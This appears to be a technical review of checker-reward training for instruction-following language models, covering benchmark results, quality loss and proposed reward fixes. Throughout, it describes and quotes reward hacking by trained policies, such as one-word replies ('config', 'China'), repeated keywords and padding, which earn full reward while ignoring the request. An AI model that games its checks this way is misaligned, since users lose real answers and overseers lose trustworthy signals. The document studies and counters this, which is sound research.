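| Training data | IFEval, single turn | IFBench, single turn | IFEval, rewriting | IFBench, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
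| Rewriting | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mix | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Single-turn training seems to carry over well to rewriting. On IFBench's constraints, the policy trained only on single-turn prompts scored three points higher at rewriting than the policy trained only on rewriting. Training on rewriting carried over much less to single-turn prompts. That policy scored 34.7 on single-turn IFBench, only 3.4 points above the untrained model's 31.3. This is probably because rewriting is easier. The model only has to change the form of existing content, whereas in a single turn it has to produce an answer and fit it to the constraint at the same time. That would also explain why all three policies score much higher on IFBench when they rewrite.

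The table has no rewriting scores from before training, so it doesn't show how much any policy improved. With 300 prompts and a single run per cell, differences of three or four points may be chance. The mix's nine-point lead on single-turn IFBench is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that varying the setting can help with new constraints as well.

Zeng and colleagues tested models in a setting that differed more from training. They trained four models on the part of VerInstruct that code can check, with no LLM judge in the reward. One of their tests, Multi-IF, contains 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, with 25 types of checkable constraint. The table shows how many points each model gained.

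| Model | IFEval | Multi-IF | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +8.3 | +7.8 | +2.7 | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +2.4 | +4.1 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2.8 | +3.0 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.9 | +12.0 | +5.1 | +5.0 | +3.3 |

Every model gained more on Multi-IF than on IFBench. So for this training set, unfamiliar constraints limited the gains more than longer conversations and changes of language did. The comparison is rough because IFBench is also the harder test, and Multi-IF changes the language and the number of turns together, so their effects can't be separated.

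### Requirements that need a judge

CFBench and FollowBench also contain judged requirements, and all eight changes in the last two columns above are gains. Two studies from October 2026 found contrary evidence.

Goldstein and colleagues tested their IFTrain policy on two benchmarks that its training constraints don't resemble. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with expert-written criteria. ComplexBench has 1,150 human-written instructions, each with a list of yes-or-no questions about the response. The policy had gained 16.0 points on IFBench, but it lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench. Losses of this size in a single training run could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that the large gain on IFBench came with no gain on the other two. Training on LIFT's own data, which also rewards content, raised the score on each by less than one point.

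In a broader test, Yoon and colleagues trained five model settings on 95,373 of Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint prompts, using only checkers for the reward. The settings were Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer), and the Tülu 3 8B DPO model. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 percent. Yoon and colleagues also compared each trained model with its starting model on nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. The trained model scored higher in only 14 of the 45 comparisons. The table gives the differences in points, except for one FollowBench measure, which counts how many difficulty levels in a row a model passes.

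| Measure | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B, thinking | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, thinking | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, prompts passed | −5.6 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| AdvancedIF, criteria met | −6.7 | +0.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 | −4.7 |
| FollowBench, prompts passed | −5.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −6.4 |
| FollowBench, requirements met | −4.3 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +3.8 | −3.1 |
| FollowBench, levels | −0.25 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
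| ComplexBench, lexical | −7.8 | −2.8 | −5.3 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| ComplexBench, semantic | −6.2 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −0.9 | −4.4 |
| ComplexBench, utility | −10.2 | −4.0 | −7.7 | −0.7 | −8.9 |
| ComplexBench, format | −0.3 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +5.4 | +3.9 |

The gains are concentrated in the format measure and in the two thinking models. Format, the measure closest to the training constraints, improved in four of the five settings. The thinking models account for nine of the 14 gains, six of them from Qwen3 4B with thinking. Several of the other gains are smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. The policy did worse than its starting model in all 15 comparisons on ComplexBench's lexical, semantic and utility measures. The lexical losses are the most surprising, because the lexical measure concerns wording, which is what keyword constraints train.

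Thinking may help because a model that first works out how to meet a constraint can still give a full answer. But the difference could also come from the length of training, since Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with thinking for three passes through the data and the other settings for four. The training prompts alone don't seem to cause the losses, because policies trained on the same prompts with a modified reward (described in a later section) beat their starting models in 40 of the 45 comparisons.

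Zeng and colleagues attribute their results to a general skill of following instructions, which they say the policy learns from accurate rewards and then applies to requirements of any kind. Their evidence is that training on checkable constraints shifted the model's attention from the constraints in the prompt toward the request, while training on judged requirements had the opposite effect. They interpret this as a sign that the policy has internalized the skill and no longer needs to attend to the constraints so closely. Attention weights are weak evidence for this, because they don't show what the model does with the text it attends to. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the skill.

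The training data offer a simpler explanation. VerInstruct's constraints come from existing responses, so a policy can usually meet them and still give a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts combine requests with constraints at random, and some of IFTrain's 29 templates explicitly forbid an answer. Three tell the model to copy the request or the instruction instead of acting on it. A policy rewarded for this may well become worse at requests that need a real answer.

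The results for Qwen2.5 7B fit this explanation. After training on IFTrain, it gained 16.0 points on IFBench and nothing on ComplexBench. After training on VerInstruct's checkable constraints, it gained 2.7 points on IFBench and 7.6 on FollowBench. IFTrain therefore helped more with unusual checkable constraints but less with judged requirements. But the studies used different tests and training settings, and nobody has yet trained on each data set under identical conditions.

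Training on constraints can also make a policy worse at tasks without any. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B base and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on IFTrain and tested them on competition mathematics problems. As training went on, the share of AIME problems solved at least once in four attempts fell, as did the share solved at least once in 32. The responses increasingly began with an answer instead of a derivation. Wei and colleagues also changed the openings directly and found that this affected whether the model reached a correct solution. This suggests that the models can still reason but begin reasoning less often.

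### What the rise in IFBench scores means

When Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored higher. In January 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported the following scores for three newer models.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.6 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.9 | 45.9 |
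| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1 | 44.6 |

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 percent each. The top score was the same as in June. These figures come from different evaluators and may reflect different settings and scoring rules, so a gap of a few points between two sources means little. But the rise from below 50 to above 80 percent is much too large to come from such differences.

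Some of it probably comes from training on similar constraints. IFTrain has been public since 2025, and the recipes for open models such as Nemotron-Cascade include it. After Pyatkin and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5 7B base model this kind of training, it scored higher on IFBench than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does in the table above. It did poorly in mathematics, so a high IFBench score evidently doesn't require broad ability.

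The test is public too, including its prompts and checkers, so a model may have seen it in training. No study cited here checks for this in IFBench, but there are findings for other benchmarks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports contamination in the training data of Olmo 3, which could be examined only because the developers publish so much of it. The paper warns against assuming that Olmo is unusual. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes coding tests in which strong results on familiar tasks drop sharply after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. A similar test for IFBench would use new templates that were unpublished when the models were released.

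General improvement can also raise the score. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B base and Qwen2.5-Math 7B only on mathematics problems, without any constraints on form. The average chance that a response would pass still rose, by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench and by 6.5 and 7.9 points on IFEval. However, the share of IFBench prompts that the models passed at least once in 32 sampled responses fell by 6.7 and 3.7 points.

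Average accuracy can rise while the number of prompts a model can solve falls, because the average measures how often the model succeeds across all attempts. Suppose a model passes each of two prompts in 30 percent of its attempts. If training raises one rate to 80 percent and lowers the other to zero, the average rises to 40 percent, although the model can now solve only one of the prompts. A leaderboard that reports average accuracy would show this as progress, and it is progress for a user who asks once, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to meet a new kind of constraint.

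The gains from mathematics alone are also small compared with the rise since 2025. Reasoning while answering may contribute more, as it seems to have done for Pyatkin and colleagues' base models. For most leading models, the contributions of reasoning, constraint training and exposure to the test can't be separated because the developers don't publish the training data.

LIFT-Bench, Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark, provides a partial check with new tasks. Each task is to write a document on a given topic that meets both checkable constraints and judged requirements on content. The score is a weighted share of the requirements met. When the requirements applied to the whole document, as in IFBench, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, the same as the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 0.84. When each requirement applied to only one section, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 and GPT-5 nano 0.59.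 Some of the failures on whole documents may be unavoidable, since the pipeline that generates the tasks doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict. But such conflicts affect every model equally, so they can't explain why GPT-5.5 outscores GPT-5 nano on single sections but not on whole documents.

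## Measuring what a passed check leaves out

One prompt in the study by Pyatkin and colleagues asks how far a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and it sells 25 more pots a day for every yuan it takes off the price. If the cut is x yuan, the daily profit is (40 − x) · (20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x = 19.6. The prompt adds four checkable constraints: at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", at least six highlighted sections, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". A model trained on checker rewards responded only with these five words in bold, repeated again and again.

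The model could have met the constraints and still included a solution by starting with the calculation and putting the bold keywords after it. The reward would have been the same with or without the calculation, so training did not encourage the model to include it.

### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain this failure with Bayes' rule. Call the request x, the constraints c and the response y. An ideal model would choose a response according to its probability given both the request and the constraints:

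p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The first factor, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the response meets the constraints. The second, p(y | x), is the probability of the response as an answer to the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. After taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

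A checker reward stands in for the first factor and leaves out the second. If the checker is reliable, the first factor is 1 for every response that passes, so only the second distinguishes passing responses from one another. For the chess club's prompt, a real announcement earns the same reward as a response that only repeats the word "tournament" three times, although hardly anybody asked for an announcement would write just the repeated word.

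The KL penalty should help in principle, because it favors responses the original model would have written. A policy that fully maximized a pass-or-fail reward minus this penalty would keep the original model's relative preferences among passing responses. But Yoon and colleagues trained with a coefficient of only 0.001, so restoring those preferences would have increased the training objective very little.

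To estimate the missing term, they take the frozen original model, give it the request without the constraints, and compute the average log-probability of the response's T tokens:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/T) · Σ log π_ref( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ).

Averaging departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the probability of the whole response. That probability shrinks with every added token, so without averaging, the second term could itself favor a one-word answer. Even the average is only a rough guide to quality, because text that repeats one phrase is also easy to predict.

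### Grading the response against the request

Pyatkin and colleagues measured the loss of quality by grading each response twice. The checkers tested the model's response to the full prompt, then GPT-4.1 rated how well the same response answered the prompt with the constraints removed. After IF-RLVR, more of the model's responses passed the checks on both IFEval and IFBench, but GPT-4.1 rated the responses lower.

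Yoon and colleagues use the same approach with newer judges. The judge gives each response one integer from 1 to 10 for its overall helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. It is also instructed to consider how well the response conforms to the constraints, even though it doesn't see any.

Hiding the constraints keeps the judge from giving credit for compliance, which the checkers already measure, but it also distorts the rating. A judge who isn't shown the user's request for an emoji after every sentence may mark the response down for its emojis. A response that ignores a difficult constraint also has an advantage because it can answer the rest of the request freely. Ratings could therefore fall after training simply because the policy complies more often.

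### How much quality falls during training

AlpacaEval 2 avoids this distortion because it consists of everyday requests without added constraints. A judge compares each response with a reference model's, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length. In Pyatkin and colleagues' main run, the Tülu 3 8B model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a loss of more than a third, though they describe the effect on other benchmarks as slight harm. Shorter responses alone shouldn't explain the drop, given the length adjustment.

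The released Tülu 3 model scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval, one point higher than before its reinforcement learning, which combined constraints with mathematics problems. This doesn't establish that mixing tasks protects quality, because that training also raised the IFEval score by only 1.3 points. *Olmo 3* provides a better comparison, between two training runs that started from the SFT version of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One run used only IFEval-style data and the other used a mix of tasks. IFEval scores were similar in both runs, but the AlpacaEval score stayed high only with the mix.

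Yoon and colleagues measured the loss in response quality on constrained prompts, using IFBench and the five settings from the previous section (Qwen3 1.7B and 4B with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B). Constraint satisfaction rose and quality fell in all five. The table gives the averages and more detailed results for Qwen3 1.7B without thinking.

| Measure | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
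| Five settings, constraint satisfaction (%) | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Five settings, response quality (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, constraint satisfaction (%) | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, response quality (1 to 10) | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, response length (tokens) | 485 | 152 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, average log-probability per token | −1.50 | −5.91 |

The last row estimates the missing term in Bayes' rule. An average of −1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22 percent, and −5.91 to about 0.3 percent. The trained policy thus writes text that was very unlikely as an answer to the request under the policy before this training.

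The losses were largest for IFBench's word constraints, which the untrained models met least often. Satisfaction also rose most for these constraints, and responses became markedly shorter. Three of the paper's examples show such responses.

| Request | Constraint | Response after IF-RLVR | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a Python function does | Use no word more than five times | "config" | 7 | 1 |
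| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | Write a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points | The four terms, each after a "!?!?" | 5 | 1 |
| Explain relativistic speed | End every sentence with an emoji | One sentence of explanation and one restating the constraint | 5 | 2 |

Goldstein and colleagues tracked the same decline in the *LIFT* study while training Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain. They sampled 200 responses to held-out prompts every ten steps. By step 180, the reward had reached 1.0 and the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. The run continued to step 390, when the median was 18 words.

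One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The policy wrote only "China" and earned the full reward. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The policy responded with a long string of nested quotation marks around numbers that started with 10 and 5 and went up to 427, although the answer to the first part of the problem is 1,771. Measuring length would not catch this second response, because it is long. Late in the run, the policy also produced empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase.

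At step 180, 57 of the 200 responses (28.5 percent) had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. The median length was 28.5 words, so at least 100 responses had fewer than 30 words, and at least 43 of those had a reward below 0.8. The reported reward of 1.0 therefore can't be an average over the held-out prompts. The policy also seems to have learned to be brief in general, even on prompts where brevity didn't help it pass.

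### How much of the loss the constraint explains

Some constraints, like the ban on repeated words in the tiramisu recipe, make a good answer impossible. If the original model ignored such constraints and the trained policy obeys them, quality will fall even without reward hacking.

Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the prompts by whether the response passed before and after training. On prompts that failed before and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Some of that drop may be unavoidable when meeting the constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that passed both times. The constraint can't explain this second drop, because the original model had already met it with a better answer. In the Python example, the original response explained the function in three sentences without using any word more than five times, so "config" wasn't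 needed to meet the limit.

The original models met the constraints on only about 27 percent of IFBench prompts, so this comparison covers at most that share, and those prompts probably had the easier constraints. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the 2.05-point loss on the harder prompts the policy could have avoided.

Yoon and colleagues' averages also imply that quality fell on the prompts that the trained policy fails. The 45 percent of prompts with a passing response after training can account for only about 0.7 to 0.9 points of the overall 1.55-point drop, depending on how many had passed before. The remaining 55 percent must therefore have lost roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points each on average. The estimate is approximate because it combines averages from five settings, but it fits the short responses in the *LIFT* run that got worse without meeting all their constraints.

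The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is further evidence against the explanation, since its requests have no added constraint that could have caused it. There is also evidence that, even without IF-RLVR, models reduce the quality of their responses more than they need to when meeting simple constraints. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added easy constraints, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. A judge rated the responses of seven instruction-tuned models 17 to 48 percent less comprehensive with a constraint than without one.

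The researchers then had three of the models first answer the request freely and then rewrite the answer to meet the constraint. The table shows how much of the original length remained, averaged over the bans on commas and on "the".

| Model | Constraint in the prompt (%) | Answer first, then rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 59 |

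Llama and Mistral can evidently write long answers without commas, but they don't when they see the ban in advance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a planning failure. For Qwen2.5, avoiding commas itself seems to be difficult, since rewriting preserved only 40 percent of the length. The table measures only word counts, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten answers were as good as the originals.

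These results weaken the objection, but they also complicate the case against checker rewards. Qwen2.5 7B lost the most, and it came out before Tülu 3 introduced checker rewards. A large difference between a model's constrained and unconstrained answers is therefore not a reliable sign that the model was trained with checker rewards.

### Released models

OLMo 3's developers released versions of its models from each stage of training, so the models can be compared before and after a given stage. Yoon and colleagues compared three models after DPO with the same models after RLVR. In all three pairs, the RLVR version met more of IFBench's constraints, but its responses were lower in quality. The DPO version also assigned those responses a lower probability than its own when given the request alone.

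This result and the finding in *Olmo 3* that a mix of tasks keeps AlpacaEval scores high can both be true, because Yoon and colleagues graded responses to prompts with constraints, while AlpacaEval tests ordinary requests. Training on a mix could preserve the quality of ordinary answers and still teach the policy to neglect the request when a constraint is present. The OLMo pairs can't show how much of the decline came from checker rewards, because other tasks in the mix could also have changed how the models write. All three pairs also come from a single training recipe.

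The leading models of 2026 have no such pair to compare. Yoon and colleagues instead had each model answer IFBench's requests with and without the constraints, and averaged quality ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models answered the plain requests well. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of every model's answers, and the drop was largest for the models that met the most constraints.

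One response, DeepSeek V4 Pro's "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scored 2.00, compared with 9.33 without the constraint. A single example doesn't show how often the model neglects a request in this way.

Yoon and colleagues observe that models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, tend to combine high constraint satisfaction with low quality. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but it would also appear without it, because obeying hard constraints unavoidably lowers quality. A model that often ignores them fails the checks but avoids that loss. Leading models also differ in size, training data and reasoning, any of which could affect both scores.

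A correlation within a single model has similar problems. Pyatkin and colleagues compared check results with quality ratings for four existing models. Responses from Tülu 3 70B that passed the checks tended to have higher quality ratings, while Qwen2.5 72B had the most negative correlation of the four. They conclude that Qwen2.5 focuses on the constraints at the expense of the request, but the constraints it met may also have been the ones that damaged answers most. Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same prompts before and after training, for prompts that passed both times, which keeps the constraint the same.

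### How reliable the quality ratings are

LLM judges are more lenient when they rate responses one at a time. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate Llama 3.1 8B's responses separately, the constrained responses scored 3.5 percent lower than the unconstrained ones. When it compared the two side by side, the gap was 23.4 percent. For a ban on bullet points and numbered lists, the separate ratings showed no loss, while the side-by-side ratings showed a loss of 12.9 percent. A short response can be accurate and well written, so a judge may not detect what it leaves out without a fuller answer to compare it with.

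The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the separate ratings combine four qualities while the side-by-side ratings measure only comprehensiveness, the quality most likely to suffer in a shorter text. Still, they suggest that rating responses one at a time, as Yoon and colleagues do for most of their results, can understate a loss. A drop of 1.55 points on a ten-point scale is large enough to show up in such ratings, but smaller losses could go unnoticed.

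Goldstein and colleagues found similar leniency when they compared judges with human annotators. The judges decided whether a response met one judged requirement, and the annotators had found that it didn't in 78 of 305 cases. Gemma 4 31B caught only 10 of these when it read the whole prompt and response, but 33 when it read only the relevant passage with a short description of the task. Judging one requirement is different from rating quality, but both can fail when a judge overlooks something missing from a long text.

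The judges' preference for longer responses has the opposite effect, since a policy that has learned to write concisely will seem worse than it is if a judge rewards length for its own sake. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked for this in 192 pairs of responses to eight of their prompts. They had GPT-4o list the factual claims in the unconstrained response and check how many remained in the constrained one. On average, only 49.8 percent did, and the responses lost claims at about the same rate as words, so the shorter responses had lost content, not just padding.

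Ten evaluators with a technical background also rated 960 pairs of responses without knowing which was which. The table compares their ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Model | Loss of comprehensiveness, human ratings (%) | Loss of comprehensiveness, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9 | 48.1 |

The close agreement supports using LLM judges for side-by-side comparisons. But these evaluators did not rate any policy before and after IF-RLVR, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. Readers can see without a judge that "config" and "China" are bad answers, but the exact size of the average loss depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments.

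For requests with one correct answer, a program can measure the loss without a judge. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added checkable format constraints to standard test problems and used programs to score both the format and the answer. One model's accuracy on GSM8K's word problems fell from 93 to 27 percent. The experiment tested existing models, not the effect of training on checkers. The same method would suit the flower-shop prompt, where a program could look for 19.6 and 10,404. The program would need to recognize those numbers in any form the constraints allow, or it would mark some correct answers wrong.

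## Adding a term for how well the request is answered

A reward made only of checkers gives a one-word response the same score as a full answer if both pass. Several teams have tried to fix this by keeping the checkers and adding a single score for the whole response. This score can come from a reward model, from a language model that judges whether the response fulfills the request, or from the probability of the response as an answer to the request. A stronger KL penalty is an alternative that takes less compute. Peng and colleagues also score individual judged requirements, which the next section covers.

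To compare the formulas, suppose the manager's prompt is "Tell the staff why there is no summer party. Use the word 'budget' exactly twice." Response A explains the reason and uses the word twice. Response B is only "Budget, budget." Response C explains the reason but uses the word once. The checker gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so the update reinforces B as much as A.

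### A threshold on a reward model's score

Pyatkin and colleagues run the 8-billion-parameter reward model from Tülu 3 on every response that earned something from the checkers. If V is the checker reward and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
- V if V ≤ 0.

They chose 7 because it is close to the reward model's average score over a large set of examples. Suppose A scores 8 and B scores 5.

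| Response | Checker reward | Advantage | Reward with threshold | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes, scores 8) | 1 | +0.71 | 2 | +1.37 |
| B (passes, scores 5) | 1 | +0.71 | 0.5 | −0.39 |
| C (fails) | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.98 |

The update now discourages B, but only because A is in the group. If the policy had written B and two failures, the rewards would be 0.5, 0 and 0, and B's advantage would be +1.41. The formula still reinforces an empty pass when no response in the group both passes and scores well. Such groups are most common with difficult constraints, where the worst reward hacking occurs.

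The next table shows what happened to the Tülu 3 8B DPO model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and threshold | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The threshold prevented 10.3 of the 12.2 points of damage on AlpacaEval 2, but it also removed more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the run with the threshold used eight responses per prompt instead of the usual 16, and its scores come from step 1,100. Longer training might have recovered some of the difference. AlpacaEval contains only ordinary requests, so its scores don't show how well the model answers when the prompt has a constraint.

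A fixed threshold can also be too high for a difficult constraint. For the tiramisu recipe without repeated words, perhaps no passing response can score above 7. All of them then lose 0.5, and the reward no longer separates a decent attempt from a useless one. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on the 32-billion-parameter model T-pro-2.1, describes a reward that instead penalizes a passing response if it scores below the average for a teacher model's answers to the same prompt. The teacher had to meet the same constraint, so a difficult constraint lowers the threshold too.

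T-pro-2.1, which handles mostly Russian requests inside a company, was trained with this penalty after a run with checkers alone in which the reward rose while the responses became much shorter. In one case, the system instruction required an acrostic on the word "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote the seven letters on separate lines and never gave the answer, 50.

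Training with the penalty raised the score on a Russian version of IFEval from 78.7 to 82.7 and the score on a public Russian chat benchmark from 92.45 to 94.88, but the score on the company's own requests fell from 66.00 to 64.34. These figures compare the trained model with its SFT starting point, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. They do show that this kind of reward can raise constraint scores at 32 billion parameters without an obvious collapse in chat quality. The developers then merged this model with two others trained for different skills. The merged model scored 79.9 on the Russian IFEval, so only 1.2 of the four points gained remained.

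One could also add the reward model's whole score to the checker reward, but this can encourage reward hacking. In a separate trial from the same report, the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the reward model's score alone. The reward model gave long responses higher scores, so the policy learned to add questions of its own and answer them. A threshold limits this kind of hacking because raising the score past the threshold earns nothing more, though a policy may still pad a mediocre response to reach it.

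The main cost of the threshold is a second model, which takes up memory and has to read every passing response.

### A yes-or-no judgment of the request

Guo and colleagues replace the score with a judgment. In their IFDecorator training method, the reward is

R = intent · pass₁ · pass₂ · … · passₙ,

where every factor is 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-32B supplies the first factor. It works out what the instruction is meant to achieve, leaving the detailed constraints aside, and decides whether the response achieves it. The other factors come from programs and, for judged requirements, from the same language model.

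In the party example, A earns 1 and both B and C earn 0, so their advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Without A, all rewards are zero and the group produces no update. An empty pass therefore earns nothing unless the judge makes a mistake, which is a clear improvement over the threshold. But more groups produce no update, so the difficulty of the training prompts matters more.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers wrote trap prompts that invite shortcuts. One type asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A policy that copies the placeholder passes a simple format check without writing a title. Other traps test for dummy list entries, repeated characters or words, and section markers with no content. The hacking rate is the share of trap prompts whose response shows at least one of these patterns. The reward doesn't use the traps, so training gives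 the policy no incentive to avoid detection.

When scripts were the only source of reward, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 65.74 percent. Guo and colleagues credit the intent check with reducing the rate from 14.53 to 7.60 percent, and even a 7-billion-parameter judge lowered it substantially. The model trained without the intent check scored 90.0 percent on IFEval, higher than any of the four models trained with it.

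The traps detect only patterns that the researchers anticipated. The one-word response "config" from the previous section matches none of them, so a low hacking rate doesn't establish that the policy answers requests well. The benchmark results offer some further evidence.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | FollowBench before | FollowBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.64 | 83.73 | 52.01 | 56.08 |
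| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.94 | 80.22 | 53.47 | 56.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.18 | 85.40 | 63.26 | 64.27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.48 | 87.43 | 62.61 | 66.76 |

FollowBench scores improved in all four cases, although Qwen2.5 7B's gain was uneven. Its score on format instructions rose from 60.67 to 73.33, but its score on content instructions fell from 57.60 to 48.80. The content category is small, so chance may have contributed to the drop. Another possible explanation is that the judge approved responses that addressed the request in general but missed details. The larger Qwen2.5 model gained 1.6 points on content instructions.

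On WildBench, a test of real user requests, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 18.32 to 30.72. Qwen2.5-32B graded the test and had also supplied the judgments in training, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly rather than from better answers. The benchmark scores also reflect the whole training method, including its selection of prompts by difficulty, not just the intent check.

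Running the judge took eight GPUs in addition to the eight that trained each of the smaller models. A smaller judge saves memory but can hurt general performance. When Qwen2.5 7B judged its own responses, its IFEval score still reached 81.89, while its average over 12 general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70. With the larger judge, the average rose slightly to 67.18.

### Why rewarding likelihood directly fails

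Yoon and colleagues wanted a signal that needs no extra model. The frozen original model can supply the term that their Bayes argument found missing, so the obvious repair is to reward that term:

r = v + α · e^ℓ if v > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here v is the fraction of constraints met, ℓ is the average log-probability given only the request, and α is 0.1. The term e^ℓ is the probability of a typical token, so it lies between 0 and 1.

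This reward made Qwen3 1.7B worse than checkers alone did. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The policy had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average probability. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71 percent in the untrained model's responses to 18 percent after this training.

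The collapse is surprising because the bonus was so small. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which raised e^ℓ from 0.22 to 0.51 and the bonus from about 0.02 to 0.05, compared with the reward of 1 for meeting every constraint. But when all the responses in a group pass, only the bonus differs between them, and low-variance amplification increases the effect of that small difference.

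### CALIF and its two bounds

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, therefore pays a fixed bonus within limits instead of rewarding ever higher likelihood. Before training, the original model writes two responses to each training prompt, one to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints. It then computes the average log-probability of both as answers to the request alone. Call the results ℓ₀ for the constrained response and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one. During training, a response with log-probability ℓ earns

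- v if ℓ < ℓ₀,
- v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0,
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁.

The lower bound represents how closely the model followed the request before training, when it was also given the constraint. A response below this bound may be a worse answer than the model gave before training, so it keeps its checker reward but gets no bonus. The upper bound represents the model's answer without the constraint. Meeting a constraint shouldn't make a response more predictable than that, so Yoon and colleagues treat anything above the upper bound as probable repetition and withdraw the whole reward. If the lower bound ℓ₀ is higher than the upper bound ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and only the upper bound applies.

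Suppose the bounds for the party prompt are −1.5 and −0.9. Response A, at −1.2, earns 1.1. Response B, "Budget, budget.", is an improbable way to explain a canceled party, so it scores −6.0 and earns 1. A response D that uses the keyword twice and then keeps repeating one sentence might reach −0.4, which earns 0. In a group of A, B, C and D, the advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00, so the update still encourages the empty response B almost as much as A. The gap between A and B widens once most responses pass. In a group with A and three responses like B, A gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

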